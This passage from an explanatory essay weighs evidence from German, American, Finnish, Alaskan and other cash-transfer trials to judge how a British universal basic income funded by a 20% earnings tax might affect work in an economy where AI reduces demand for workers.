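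This supports the columnist, but mainly for the long-term unemployed. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, found that cash alone substantially improved mental health and wellbeing among the Germans, most of whom had jobs. Recipients also reported a greater sense of purpose, and part of the gain lasted after the payments ended. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity links these gains to a stronger feeling of control over their lives. The Americans' wellbeing also improved in the first year, but returned to the comparison group's level in the second.

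It is unclear why the German gains lasted and the American ones faded. The German payment was larger relative to recipients' incomes, and they used some of it to save, sleep more and see friends. A bookkeeper who is made redundant may not get the same result, because she would have lost the routine and colleagues that most of the Germans kept. Her situation would be closer to that of the unemployed people of Marienthal.

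Britain is now moving towards guaranteed work for care leavers, the group that Wales had paid unconditionally. On 30 November 2026 the government announced in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Care leavers to be fast-tracked into work through guaranteed jobs scheme* (2026) that care leavers would receive a fully funded job from the first day of a Universal Credit claim. It decided this before the measured results of the Welsh payment were available. The Austrian evidence gives some reason to expect the jobs to help, provided the work is useful. Participants might soon notice if AI could do the same work better. Nobody has tested whether a job still provides purpose and recognition when everyone involved knows it is unnecessary.

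### Applying the trials to a country changed by AI

In most of these trials, people received extra money on top of the income they already had. A bookkeeper who lost her salary and received a UBI would be much poorer, and would have every reason to look for another job. The American and German results show how people behave when they become richer, so they are a poor guide to her behaviour. They apply better to people who keep their jobs and gain from the scheme.

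Many of those neighbours would not gain, however, because somebody has to fund the payments. The care worker in the earlier example broke even under a 20% tax on earnings. She would have no extra money to spend on time off, but the tax would give her less reason to work extra hours. The American and German trials did not impose such a tax, so they can't show whether she would turn down overtime.

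Finland's result is slightly reassuring, since a change of 23 points in the reward for working had little effect on unemployed people. But people already in work can adjust their hours more easily and might respond more. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the taxes and scale of a national scheme could alter their findings.

Scale matters because a few hundred recipients can't change a labour market. A care home can replace one worker who cuts her hours, but if every care worker in town does the same, it has to raise pay, close beds or buy machines. Attitudes could also change, since it may be easier to leave a job when half the neighbours have done so. The large number of American pilots does not solve the problem of scale. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) review employment effects using the Stanford Basic Income Lab's list, which includes any programme that pays regular, unconditional cash,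 even if it doesn't pay everyone in a town.

The trials were also temporary, but this may have distorted their results less than critics assume. In standard economic theory, people who know that a payment will end save most of it. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that their recipients should have saved about 90%, but the recipients spent nearly all of it as it arrived. A permanent payment might therefore have had a similar effect on their working hours in the first three years, though its effect on what a 16-year-old decides to study could be quite different.

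Alaska's oil dividend provides the best evidence about a payment that is both universal and permanent. Ioana Marinescu, who commented on Stockwood's idea for *Fortune*, studied the dividend with the economist Damon Jones. Bernhard and colleagues report that the two found no effect on employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. But the dividend is too small to live on. The American trial paid more than seven times as much as the dividend and nearly twice as much as a £4,800 UBI would, so a modest British scheme might reduce work by less than the trial did.

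How much such a reduction would matter depends on how AI changes the demand for workers. Suppose 30 million people want jobs and a UBI leads 4% of them, or 1.2 million, to stop working. If employers still need all 30 million, 1.2 million jobs will go unfilled. The country will produce less, and if the people who leave earned £24,000 each, the 20% tax will raise £5.8bn a year less to fund the UBI. With unemployment at 4.6%, Britain is much closer to this situation than to one in which millions of people have no prospect of a job.

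Now suppose AI has reduced the number of jobs to 25 million, so that five million people are looking for work. If 1.2 million employees leave, unemployed people can take their places. Output and tax revenue need not fall much, and the number still looking for work drops to 3.8 million. Shorter hours would also help share out the remaining work.

That assumes the unemployed can do the jobs that other people leave. A redundant bookkeeper could take over from a receptionist within weeks, but would need about three years of training to replace a nurse. If AI mostly removed office jobs while a UBI mostly encouraged care workers to cut their hours, Britain could have both mass unemployment and understaffed care homes.
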